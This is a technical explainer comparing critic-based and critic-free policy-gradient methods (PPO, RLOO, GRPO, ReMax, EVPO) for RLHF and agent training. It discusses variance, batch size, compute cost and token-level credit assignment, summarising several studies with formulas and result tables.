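RLOO's baseline is a noisy estimate of the prompt's average score. If the scores for a prompt have variance $\sigma^2$, the average of the $k-1$ other scores has variance $\sigma^2/(k-1)$, and the advantage has variance $\sigma^2k/(k-1)$. With a perfectly known average as the baseline, the advantage would have variance $\sigma^2$. RLOO's variance is twice that when $k$ is 2, a third higher when $k$ is 4, and 7% higher when $k$ is 16.

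GRPO centres the scores in the same way, then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_k)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_k)}.$$

In the example, the standard deviation is 0.61, so the advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts in the update. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio and, as Lambert notes, usually puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward. The AI company DeepSeek developed GRPO, which is best known for its use in reasoning models, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also credits it with bringing a large general model closer to human preferences.

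The table applies all four methods to the same scores, assuming that past rewards average 0 and that the greedy answer scores 1.5.

| Method | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0.5 | Score 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, moving average | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ReMax | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| RLOO | 1.33 | 0 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| GRPO | 1.63 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.82 |

### The case for dropping the critic

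Ahmadian and colleagues at the AI company Cohere made the best-known case against PPO in RLHF. They trained Pythia-6.9B on two preference datasets, TL;DR (93,000 comparisons of Reddit post summaries) and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, or HH (112,000 comparisons). They also trained Llama-7B on HH. For each combination of model and dataset, every method that needed a reward model used the same one.

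GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers to 1,000 test prompts with the datasets' own summaries or preferred replies. These are the percentages of comparisons that each model won:

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 answers | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 answers | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, 4 answers | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RAFT, 2 answers | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
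| REINFORCE, moving average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

The vanilla policy gradient keeps the critic as a baseline but uses λ = 1 and no clipping. RAFT samples several answers and fine-tunes the policy only on the highest-scoring one. RLOO learns from all of them, and it beat RAFT in every comparison when both used the same number of answers. When the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 or 5 to the scores, RAFT's reward fell much further than RLOO's, since noise can change which answer scores highest.

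With four sampled answers per prompt, RLOO's win rate was 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points higher than PPO's in three comparisons. Going from two answers to four raised RLOO's average win rate only from 61.3% to 61.9%, and it lowered RLOO's win rate with Pythia on HH.

Ahmadian and colleagues then trained Llama on HH using PPO with λ = 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0. The reward fell steadily as λ fell. They did not test values between 0.95 and 1, the range where Venkatraman and colleagues later found a setting that beat λ = 1 on reasoning puzzles.

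Clipping also made little difference. On average, PPO clipped less than 5% of the loss in a batch, and removing the clip either had no effect or helped slightly. But these runs took two gradient steps per batch with a learning rate of one millionth, so there was little to clip. Clipping could matter more in a run that reuses each batch many times.

### Does a pre-trained start make variance unimportant?

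Ahmadian and colleagues attribute their results to the policy's starting point. For a robot that starts out moving at random, it can be worth accepting the bias of bootstrapping to reduce variance. A language model starts RLHF after pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, so it already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens. After the first token of an answer, their Llama model put about 60% of the probability on the most likely token and over 90% on the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. They infer that the gradient estimates already vary little, so the bias isn't worth accepting.

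They also treat the whole answer as one action, as in a bandit problem, and see no need to estimate the value of a partial answer. In support, they cite the comparison in which REINFORCE with a moving average, which has no critic, did 0.3 to 3 points better than the vanilla policy gradient, which has one.

The figures on token probabilities are weaker evidence than they look. If the most probable token has a 60% chance at every position, the chance of sampling it 40 times in a row is about one in 750 million. So two sampled answers will almost always differ, and the gradient depends on how much their scores differ.

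An experiment in the ReMax paper tests the claim more directly. Li and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B, a pre-trained model, on HH using REINFORCE without a baseline. The reward barely improved, which they attribute to the high variance of the gradients. Training worked when they used the greedy answer's score as the baseline. So starting from a pre-trained model does not by itself make variance harmless. Some of that variance may have come from the reward model's arbitrary zero point, and any reasonable baseline would remove that part.

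The results in *Back to Basics* also support this. RLOO's baseline is better than a moving average because it adapts to the prompt, and RLOO scored 3.5 to 9.7 points higher. Lower variance probably explains part of the difference, though RLOO also had several answers per prompt to learn from.

The λ sweep supports the narrower claim that bootstrapping was not worth its bias in these runs, but it doesn't show why. Lowering λ would also reduce the reward if the variance were high and the critic were bad, because more of the critic's errors would reach the policy. Similarly, a critic that predicts values badly will do no better than a moving average, even if accurate values for partial answers would have helped.

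### A PPO model that wrote 16 tokens

On HH, the PPO-trained Llama model's answers averaged 16.5 tokens. The average was 39.1 tokens for the vanilla policy gradient, 47.2 for REINFORCE with a moving average, 60.6 for RLOO with four answers, and 104.4 for DPO. When asked why it hurts to stretch too hard, the PPO model replied, "Stretching too hard can cause muscle soreness or injury." The RLOO models gave the same explanation and then advised stretching gradually. GPT-4 was instructed to pick the more helpful reply, so it is not surprising that PPO lost most of these comparisons.

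The other methods produced longer answers with the same reward model, so the scores alone can't explain why PPO's answers were short. The critic may underrate unfinished answers, which at λ below 1 would reward the policy for stopping early. This is a guess, but it fits the results for vanilla policy gradient, which also has a critic but uses λ = 1, so the critic can't bias the gradient. Its answers had more than twice as many tokens as PPO's and won 52.3% of comparisons, while PPO's won 32.0%.

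So 20.3 of the 32.1 points between PPO and RLOO disappear with the critic still in place. Since clipping hardly mattered, most of those 20.3 points probably come from λ. The remaining 11.8 points are a fairer estimate of what RLOO gained over a critic in this setting, though they also include the benefit of extra answers per prompt.

The tuning was also uneven. Ahmadian and colleagues tried three learning rates for RLOO and RAFT but only two for PPO and the vanilla policy gradient. All four methods ended up with the lowest rate tried, so an even lower one might have worked better. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, call this search somewhat limited. An earlier version of their benchmark, *Back-to-Basics Revisited*, extended the comparison to sixteen algorithms and searched their settings extensively.

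Independent evidence suggests that PPO can do much better than it did for Ahmadian and colleagues, whose PPO lost to DPO by 30 points with Llama on HH. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) found that PPO beat DPO in every experiment, on dialogue and code. According to that study, PPO's best results depend on normalising the advantages, using large batches and slowly updating the reference model.

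The ReMax experiments are closer still. Li and colleagues trained Llama2-7B on HH, with three runs per method and PPO settings tuned in earlier work. Their PPO model wrote 132 tokens on average and reached a reward of 5.13, the same as ReMax, while DPO reached 2.63. Llama2 is newer than the Llama-7B used in *Back to Basics*, but that hardly explains answers eight times as long.

### Other comparisons with reward models

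ReMax and PPO tied on reward, but GPT-4 chose ReMax's answers over PPO's on 63.6% of 805 questions from a different test set. ReMax's answers on HH were 35% longer than PPO's, and Li and colleagues suspect that biases in the preference data led the reward model to score longer answers higher. If GPT-4 favours longer answers too, the win rate is weak evidence of which method estimates advantages better.

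Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024) similarly reports that its implementation of RLOO was competitive with PPO when GPT-4 judged the answers, and that it consistently beat DPO and similar methods. This claim is much smaller and more believable than a lead of 10 to 32 points.

More recent experiments mostly compare critic-free methods with one another. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 20,000 prompts, using a reward model based on about 700,000 human comparisons. On a set of difficult chat questions, GRPO scored 46.8 and RLOO 44.6, both with four answers per prompt, while ReMax scored 45.1. The 2.2-point spread on one benchmark is too small to rank the three methods, and the test did not include PPO.

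By 2026, RLOO had become a common choice for preference training. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) compares its method against RLOO with two answers per prompt. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) starts from RLOO and GRPO and changes only the reward model, updating it during training instead of keeping it frozen. With RLOO, this raised the win rate by 6.3% on TL;DR summaries and by 5.2% to 8.0% on dialogue. Improving the reward model may now help more than choosing a better baseline from among these.

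### Memory, time and the number of prompts

Removing the critic frees more memory than one copy of the model takes up, because training a critic also requires storing its gradients and the optimiser's running statistics. Li and colleagues report that ReMax saves about 46% of GPU memory for a 7-billion-parameter model, and Hugging Face reports that RLOO saves 50–70%, depending on model size.

The saving in time depends on how long it takes to write an answer compared with training on it. For each prompt, PPO generates one answer and trains two networks, while ReMax generates two answers and trains one network. These are the times for Llama2-7B on four GPUs, with part of the data moved to ordinary memory to make PPO fit:

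| Method | Generating, per iteration | Training, per iteration | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.1 s | 52.9 s | 6.0 hours |
| ReMax | 10.6 s | 25.8 s | 2.8 hours |

Part of ReMax's gain comes from the memory it frees, which allowed batches a third larger. Generation took a small share of the training time here, so doubling it added little. With answers of many thousands of tokens, generation could take most of the time, and a second answer used only as a baseline would be much harder to justify. RLOO and GRPO also generate several answers per prompt, but they train on all of them.

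Sampling more answers per prompt also reduces the number of prompts that fit in a batch. A batch of 512 answers covers 512 prompts with one answer each, 128 with four, or 32 with 16. PPO can work with a single answer per prompt, as Wei and colleagues note, while GRPO needs at least two and often uses many more. For general preference training, the variety of prompts may matter more than the quality of the baseline. REINFORCE++ needs only one answer per prompt and normalises over the whole batch. In Hu and colleagues' test it scored 46.7, practically the same as GRPO with four answers per prompt.

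### One advantage for the whole answer

Suppose the answer that scored 2 in the earlier example contains a false sentence but is otherwise excellent. RLOO gives every token an advantage of 1.33, including those in the false sentence, so this update makes the mistake more likely. If the reward model penalizes the mistake, answers without it will score higher on average, and over many samples the policy will learn to avoid it. The shared advantage is therefore noisy for individual tokens, but it does not bias the gradient.

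A critic can reduce this noise by predicting a lower value once the false sentence appears. Sampled answers can't do this, because they diverge after a few words and their scores don't estimate the value of a particular half-finished answer.

The noise grows with length because each additional token adds its own gradient, multiplied by the same advantage. In *Back to Basics*, every method except DPO produced answers of about 60 tokens or fewer, at least for Llama on HH, so sharing one advantage across all tokens could do little harm. Good results on such short answers don't show that a shared advantage would work as well for answers of thousands of tokens.

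### When the scores tie

If all the answers to a prompt get the same score, RLOO and GRPO give each an advantage of zero. The policy learns nothing from them, even though generating and scoring them took as much computation as usual. ReMax has the same problem whenever the sampled answer matches the greedy one.

Ties are most common with verifiable rewards. If the policy solves a problem 90% of the time, 66% of four-answer groups will be all correct or all incorrect, as will 19% of 16-answer groups. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), which trains on problems with checkable answers, stores answers with nonzero advantages until there are enough for a full batch. This avoids empty updates, but generating the discarded answers still takes compute. It also shifts training towards problems of medium difficulty, where ties are rarest.

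A reward model's graded scores rarely tie exactly unless the answers are identical, and identical answers become more likely as the policy grows more certain. Near-ties are a bigger concern. If four answers score 1.01, 1.00, 0.99 and 1.00, the differences may only be errors in the reward model. RLOO's advantages stay tiny in that case, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which enlarges its advantages to ordinary size.

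With a critic, PPO can still learn from a prompt when all the sampled answers earn the same reward. If the critic predicted a 70% chance of success before the first token and all four answers are correct, the first token of each answer gets an advantage of 0.3 at λ = 1.

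## When is a critic worth its cost?

A critic is most useful when each update uses few answers or when the answers are very long. It reduces noise in the gradient estimate, but so does a larger batch. GRPO, which has no critic, therefore catches up with PPO as batches grow and then needs less compute. The evidence comes mostly from mathematics and agent tasks with verifiable rewards.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in their survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, that methods without a critic dominate current practice, although some researchers argue that critics help on long tasks. Earlier comparisons could not settle the question because most used a single batch size.

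### PPO leads with small batches

Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They varied the task, the number of answers per update, and how much PPO relied on its critic. Both methods used the same policy loss and started from the same policy.

In the mathematics runs, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on 10,000 problems and wrote up to 4,096 tokens per answer. PPO used a length-dependent λ with α = 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. In a long answer, the actual score then has a weight of about 0.00005, 0.14 or 0.51 in the first token's advantage, so α = 0.1 relies very heavily on the critic. These are the average accuracies on five test sets, over three runs per setting:

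| Answers per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3% | 42.4% | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| 16 | 43.3% | 44.7% | 45.2% | 44.3% |
| 64 | 44.9% | 45.9% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| 256 | 46.5% | 46.0% | 47.3% | 47.2% |
| 1,024 | 48.3% | 46.3% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| 4,096 | 48.1% | 46.9% | 48.2% | 48.1% |

The best PPO setting led GRPO by 2.7 points with 4 answers per update and by 1.9 points with 16. With 1,024 or more, GRPO beat the PPO setting with α = 0.1 and tied with the other two. Wei and colleagues count a difference as a lead only if it is more than twice its standard error. Every run made the same number of updates, so the runs in the last row used 1,024 times as many answers as those in the first.

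The second language-model task was much longer. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model typed commands into a computer terminal for up to 64 turns, and hidden tests then checked the result. These are the average scores on two sets of terminal tasks:

| Attempts per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1% | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| 512 | 32.9% | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| 2,048 | 38.9% | 39.1% | 38.5% |

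PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512, and all three methods tied at 2,048. Each setting had only one training run, so luck could explain part of any gap. For example, the better of the two PPO settings at 128 was the worse one at 512.

The remaining runs trained tiny networks on two simulated control tasks, swinging a pole upright and making a two-legged runner move forward. Each attempt lasted 5, 25 or 200 actions, and the reward came only at the end. On the pole task, GRPO overtook PPO with α = 0.1 at a batch size of 4 for attempts of 5 actions, 256 for 25 actions, and 65,536 for 200 actions. On the runner task with 200 actions, PPO with α = 0.5 or 1.5 was still ahead of GRPO at a batch size of 65,536. Across all the tasks, Wei and colleagues report that GRPO finished ahead of PPO in six of seven comparisons with α = 0.1, but in only six of 16 with the two larger values.

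The control tasks probably make a critic look more useful than it would be for language models. The final reward in those tasks was a sum of rewards for each step, and PPO's critic received the running total as input while the policy did not. Near the end of a 200-action attempt, the critic's input therefore already included most of the score. When a reward model scores a finished answer, there is no running total to give the critic.

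### Noise averages out but bias remains

Wei and colleagues explain these results by the direction of the estimated gradient. Common optimisers such as AdamW largely ignore the gradient's length, so an update depends mostly on where the gradient points. The cosine between the estimated and true gradients is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For a batch of $B$ answers, its expected value is approximately

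$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

The alignment $c$ is the cosine that would remain if averaging removed all the noise, and bias can lower it. The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of the gradient estimate from one answer, divided by the squared length of the average estimate.

If the gradient estimates are scaled so that their average has length 1, the average's component along the true gradient is $c$. Noise averages to zero, so it doesn't change the expected size of that component, but it increases the squared length of a batch's estimate to $1+\nu/B$ on average. Dividing $c$ by the square root of this gives the formula. The approximation is good when the estimated gradient's length varies little between batches.

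In a hypothetical case where PPO has $c=0.6$ and $\nu=100$ and GRPO has $c=0.9$ and $\nu=1{,}000$, PPO's estimate has more bias and less noise than GRPO's.

| Batch size | PPO's expected cosine | GRPO's expected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 128 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 620 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 4,096 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

Setting the two expressions equal and solving for the batch size gives the crossover. If $k$ is the square of GRPO's alignment divided by PPO's, here $(0.9/0.6)^2=2.25$, then

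$$B^*=\frac{\nu_{\text{GRPO}}-k\,\nu_{\text{PPO}}}{k-1}=\frac{1{,}000-2.25\times100}{1.25}=620.$$

Beyond 620, GRPO keeps improving while PPO stays just below 0.6. If PPO bootstraps less, its alignment might rise to 0.85 and its noise scale to 300. The crossover would then move to 5,480, and even with unlimited data the two methods would differ by only 0.05, which would look like a tie in most experiments. Seven of the 16 comparisons with the larger values of α ended in a tie, including all four with language models.

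Longer tasks delay the crossover because they are noisier. Wei and colleagues prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the variance of the simplest policy-gradient estimate grows at most in proportion to the number of actions. If both noise scales in the hypothetical example doubled, the crossover would double to 1,240.

The researchers checked the formula on the control tasks, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million attempts. They measured $c$ and $\nu$ with batches of 65,536 and used them to predict the cosine for smaller batches. The median error was 0.003 for the runner and 0.015 for the pole. Going from 5 actions to 200 raised GRPO's noise scale from 144 to 4,032 for the runner and from 13 to 533 for the pole.

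On the runner, PPO always had lower alignment than GRPO, but its noise scale was lower in only 66 of 90 comparisons. So a critic can add bias without reducing noise. The formula was not tested on language models, where reused data and adaptive optimisers weaken the link between the cosine and progress. The results for mathematics and terminal agents fit the same pattern, but they may have other explanations.

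### What the critic costs in GPU-hours

On the terminal tasks, PPO with α = 0.5 and 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512. Wei and colleagues estimate that the PPO run needed 91 GPU-hours and the GRPO run 342. The PPO figure excludes about 50 hours of critic pre-training, which all the PPO runs shared. A team training a single model would also have to pre-train the critic, so a fairer total for PPO is about 141 hours, or 41% of GRPO's. Each figure comes from one run.

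With 2,048 attempts per update, GRPO matched both PPO settings using 18–29% less compute. In mathematics, GRPO reached the highest average score with 1,024 answers per update, and larger batches used more compute without a clear gain.

Critics are well suited to terminal agents because generating the agents' attempts is expensive. Generation took about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU-hours, and the computers on which the agents run their commands add further costs. Training a second network takes little compute by comparison, so it is worthwhile if it reduces the number of attempts needed.

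### Explained variance and when to trust the critic

A critic can also be harmful early in a run and useful later. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, use explained variance to decide when to rely on it:

$$\text{EV}=1-\frac{\text{Var}(G-\hat V)}{\text{Var}(G)}.$$

Explained variance compares the variance of the returns before and after subtracting the critic's predictions. A value of 1 means the predictions account for all the variation, and 0 means they do no better than a constant. A negative value means subtracting the predictions makes the returns more scattered.

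The sign matters because each return is the true value of the text so far plus the luck of the tokens still to come. Let $P_B$ be the variance of the true values in the batch, $R$ the variance due to luck, and $P_A$ the variance of the critic's errors. The returns have variance $P_B+R$. Subtracting the critic's predictions removes the true values but adds the errors, which leaves $P_A+R$. Therefore

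$$\text{EV}=\frac{P_B-P_A}{P_B+R},$$

which is positive exactly when the critic's errors vary less than the values it is trying to predict.

Suppose $P_B$ is 0.04 and $R$ is 0.15. A new critic with $P_A=0.06$ increases the variance from 0.19 to 0.21, so its explained variance is −0.11. After more training, $P_A$ might fall to 0.01, which reduces the variance to 0.16 and raises the explained variance to 0.16. Even a perfect critic would have an explained variance of only 0.21, because $R$ comes from chance and no critic can remove it. A good critic can therefore have a low positive explained variance on an unpredictable task.

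Explained variance also ignores constant errors, because adding 3 to every prediction doesn't change the variance of the errors. It has to be computed against actual returns; it was misleading in Qi and colleagues' experiment because the targets included the critic's own predictions.

EVPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and computes the explained variance within the group. If the result is positive, it subtracts the critic's predictions, as PPO does with λ = 1. Otherwise it subtracts the group's average score. The critic keeps training in both cases, so EVPO needs as much memory as PPO.

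Pan and colleagues first tested whether a poor critic harms training. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the critic's explained variance stayed near or below zero for about the first 150 steps of PPO, while gradients were large and success was rare. Training became faster and steadier when they used the batch average for the first 50 steps or pre-trained the critic for 200. On FrozenLake, a game about crossing a slippery grid, adding random noise to a trained critic made the policy worse, and enough noise made it collapse.

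The main comparison used 3-billion-parameter models for the games and WebShop (a simulated online shop), and a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. All rewards were verifiable. StarPO-S is a variant of PPO, and DAPO is a variant of GRPO.

| Method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.5% | 33.2% |
| PPO | 31.4% | 61.1% | 25.2% | 37.3% |
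| StarPO-S | 45.5% | 35.9% | 17.8% | 37.1% |
| GRPO | 15.6% | 23.4% | 14.3% | 37.9% |
| DAPO | 16.2% | 20.7% | 12.7% | 38.5% |
| EVPO | 60.4% | 68.4% | 30.3% | 41.6% |

EVPO came first on every task, with a large lead on Sokoban. Its lead in mathematics is less convincing because each test had only 32 questions, with 16 attempts at each, and its 3.1-point margin over DAPO is equivalent to one question. The table also gives each method's best score during training. In a separate test, switching at an explained variance of zero worked better than switching at ±0.1 or ±0.2.

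Pan and colleagues prove that switching never gives more variance than the better of the two baselines, but the proof assumes that the true explained variance is known. An estimate of explained variance from a small group can have the wrong sign. Choosing the baseline for a set of answers from those answers' own scores also breaks the condition for an unbiased gradient. TETHER avoids this problem with its one-batch delay.

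Once a critic's explained variance is above zero, increasing it further does not guarantee a better policy. In Wei and colleagues' mathematics runs, a critic with privileged information explained 97% of the variance at the last token, while an ordinary critic explained 53%. The resulting policies differed in accuracy by at most 0.9 points on held-out problems.

### Critics return for long agent tasks

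Z.ai trained earlier versions of its GLM models with GRPO but returned to PPO with a critic for GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters released in June 2026. According to the news article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the model's tasks ran so long that the team had to divide attempts into pieces, which made the attempts hard to average.

One reason to divide an attempt is compaction, where the agent replaces its earlier history with a summary when its context window fills up. Two attempts at the same task may then have different numbers of pieces, each starting from a different summary. A group average would compare pieces with different starting points, whereas a critic can estimate the value of each piece from its own text.

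Long attempts also cause delays. To avoid idle hardware, many agent projects train asynchronously, with some machines generating attempts while others update the policy. Suppose GRPO samples eight attempts at a task, and seven take ten minutes while the last takes an hour. The seven finished attempts must wait 50 minutes until the group's average reward can be computed, and by then the policy that generated them is out of date.

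*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the method Z.ai used for GLM-5.2's agent training. The model makes one attempt per task and is trained on each attempt as soon as it finishes. There is no group of attempts to average, so the method depends on a good critic. The researchers pre-train the critic on more data and update it twice for every policy update. They also freeze its attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, because the critic's gradients were unstable there. The policy update excludes tokens whose probability has changed too much since sampling.

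The experiments used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with 128 attempts per update. The GRPO runs below used the same rule for dropping tokens, and the rewards were verifiable. The first four tests are mathematics problems that the model could use Python to solve, and the last consists of real software bugs.

| Test | GRPO | One attempt with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.5% | 97.3% |
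| BeyondAIME | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| HMMT November 2025 | 84.0% | 88.3% |
| IMOAnswerBench | 70.0% | 74.0% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 27.0% | 29.8% |

In mathematics, the gap appeared only after about 400 steps. The rule for dropping tokens mattered more than the critic. Without that rule, GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps. Its last valid BeyondAIME score before then was 54.8%, 16 points below the GRPO result in the table.

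The gain also depended on how the researchers trained the critic. With one critic update per policy update, accuracy on BeyondAIME was 69.8%, slightly below GRPO's. Training all of the critic's parameters lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 to 90.6%, also below GRPO's. Replacing the critic with an average of the last eight rewards for each task gave an accuracy of 79.8% on AIME 2025, no better than the 80.4% before reinforcement learning.

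The result fits Wei and colleagues' finding that PPO clearly led on terminal tasks at this batch size of 128 attempts per update. Hou and colleagues did not vary the batch size, so GRPO might catch up with larger batches. Z.ai seems satisfied with the method, since SemiAnalysis lists it among the notable techniques behind GLM-5.2 and its successor GLM-5.3. A follow-up, *Li²SAO* (2026), combines group comparisons with a critic.

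### Is a short answer close to a one-step problem?

Ahmadian and colleagues argue against PPO by treating the whole answer as one action. If that is a good approximation, the only prediction needed is the expected score before the first token, which can be estimated without a critic from the scores of a few other answers to the same prompt. Some evidence from outside language models supports this. BestHub's *Is GRPO Obsolete?* summarises a 2025 comparison in which GRPO trailed PPO on long control tasks that could not end early but matched it on short ones, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

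If each token determines an equal share of the variance in an answer's score, a perfect critic at λ = 1 removes the share due to earlier tokens. This share is zero at the first token and nearly all of the variance at the last, so it averages about half, whatever the answer's length. A perfect estimate of the prompt's average score removes none of this variance, so by this rough calculation, using the critic instead helps about as much as doubling the batch. The critic helps more if the opening determines the score, and almost not at all if the last sentence does.

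Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much time a doubled batch takes. In the ReMax experiments with short answers and a reward model, generation was quick and the critic roughly doubled the training time, so even a perfect critic would have saved only about as much time as it added. For terminal agents, generation takes most of the time, so doubling the batch adds much more time than training a critic. Lowering λ could remove more noise in either case, but it helps only if the critic's predictions are accurate enough to limit the bias.

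### What this implies for training on a reward model

None of these studies trained on a reward model. Pan and colleagues list learned reward models among the cases where results may differ, and Hou and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not apply to RLHF without agents or to shorter answers.

Still, the results suggest that a critic matters less when a reward model scores single answers of a few hundred tokens. Shorter answers should mean less noise, so sampled baselines should match PPO at smaller batches than they did in mathematics, where the best PPO setting led by only 0.8 points with 256 answers per update. Graded scores also rarely tie, so nearly every group of answers gives the policy a training signal. A critic has to learn the reward model's arbitrary offset for each prompt, which a sampled baseline cancels automatically. These are reasons to start without a critic, but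 only a direct test could confirm the choice. Wei and colleagues' language-model runs also omitted the KL penalty that is standard in preference training.

The argument for a critic is stronger when only one answer per prompt can get a score, for instance when the feedback comes from live users. Hou and colleagues simulated this with a writing task. A language model judged each text's quality and style, and the preferred style changed during training. Their method adapted faster than a baseline that averaged the last 128 rewards. They did not compare it with sampling several answers per prompt, which would avoid the delay caused by averaging past rewards, because all the scores in a group reflect the current preference.

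Explained variance is easy to monitor with a reward model, but it can make a critic look much better than it is. In the earlier example, two cooking answers score 10 and 11, and two legal answers score −3 and −2. A critic that predicts 10.5 throughout both cooking answers and −2.5 throughout both legal answers has an explained variance of 0.994 over the whole batch. Its explained variance within each prompt is zero, because it has learned only the prompt's average score, which we could have estimated from a few sampled answers.

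## Does it help to give each token its own credit?

Credit assignment means working out which parts of an answer deserve the credit or blame for its score. Giving each token its own credit has improved training in several experiments, including some with reward models, but it is less clear that the gains come from knowing which tokens mattered. In one dialogue experiment, spreading the score evenly over the answer gave most of the benefit, although an even spread contains no information about individual tokens.

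### How a correct sentence gets the blame

Suppose an answer has ten sentences. Each is true or false with equal probability, and each true one adds 1 to the score, so the average score is 5. An answer with only three true sentences scores 3, and a method with one advantage per answer gives every token an advantage of −2. Training then makes the three true sentences less likely, along with the seven false ones. A true sentence gets a negative advantage in about 25% of the answers that contain it, and an advantage of zero in about another 25%.

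Sound sentences still get more credit on average, so the errors cancel over many answers, but slowly. For the choice between a sound and a false version of one sentence, the gradient estimate has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.75, with the other nine sentences causing all the variation. Averaging over 9 answers reduces the standard error to the size of the mean, and averaging over 144 reduces it to a quarter of the mean. With 100 sentences per answer instead of ten, it would take 99 answers rather than 9 to reduce the standard error to the size of the mean. If the sentence had its own advantage of +0.5 or −0.5, a single answer would give the exact gradient.

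PPO relies on its critic to solve this problem, but real critics are often inaccurate, so researchers have looked for token-level information elsewhere.

### Spreading the score by attention

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, took the information from inside the reward model. When a reward model computes its score at the final token, its last attention layer gives each token of the answer a weight, which determines how much that token feeds into the result. Chan and colleagues average these weights over the layer's attention heads, rescale them to add up to 1, and give each token its share of the score:

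$$\hat r_t=\alpha_t\, r(x,y).$$

If an answer scores 2 and its four tokens have weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, their rewards are 0.2, 0.4, 1.2 and 0.2. Dividing the score this way adds almost no computation, because the reward model computes the weights anyway. However, the policy and the reward model must split text into the same tokens.

Chan and colleagues compared this method with ordinary PPO and with spreading the score evenly across tokens. The figures are rewards averaged over all of training, with 95% confidence intervals. A sentiment classifier scored the film reviews, and reward models trained on human comparisons scored the other two tasks.

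| Task and policy | Score at the end | Even spread | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Summaries, 6 billion parameters | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Dialogue, 7 billion parameters | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

The attention weights clearly helped on film reviews but made no clear difference on summaries. On dialogue they raised the reward by 0.77, but spreading credit evenly across tokens raised it by 0.66. An automatic judge preferred the attention-trained dialogue model to the ordinary PPO model 69% of the time, but that test did not include the model trained with evenly spread credit.

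Spreading the score evenly can help because λ shrinks the effect of later rewards on earlier tokens' advantages. With λ = 0.95 and a 300-token answer, a score at the end reaches the first token's advantage with a weight of about 0.0000002. If every token gets 1/300 of the score, about 7% of it reaches the first token directly. Longer answers should therefore benefit more, as Chan and colleagues found. When they forced GPT-2 to write longer reviews, ordinary PPO often reached a good policy and then lost it, while training with either kind of spread stayed stable. They did little tuning, however, and a λ closer to 1 might have had a similar effect.

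Attention weights are also never negative, a flaw that Chan and colleagues acknowledge. If an otherwise good answer contains a glaring error, the reward model may attend heavily to the error, which then receives the largest share of the answer's positive score.

### Which redistributions are safe?

Giving tokens extra rewards to speed up learning is called reward shaping. It can change what the policy learns, but one form of it leaves the best policy unchanged. Potential-based shaping assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every partial answer and adds the change in potential to each token's reward:

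$$r'_t=r_t+\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t).$$

The intermediate potentials cancel when summed over a whole answer. If a finished answer has zero potential, the total reward changes by $-\Phi(x)$, which is the same for every answer to prompt $x$, so the ranking of the answers doesn't change.

Substituting the shaped reward into the TD error shows what it does in PPO:

$$\delta'_t=r_t+\big[\hat V(s_{t+1})+\Phi(s_{t+1})\big]-\big[\hat V(s_t)+\Phi(s_t)\big].$$

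This is the ordinary TD error of a critic that predicts $\hat V+\Phi$, so potential-based shaping amounts to adjusting the critic. At λ = 1, shaping changes only the baseline. At lower λ, a potential close to the true value reduces bias, while a poor one adds bias until the critic learns to compensate.

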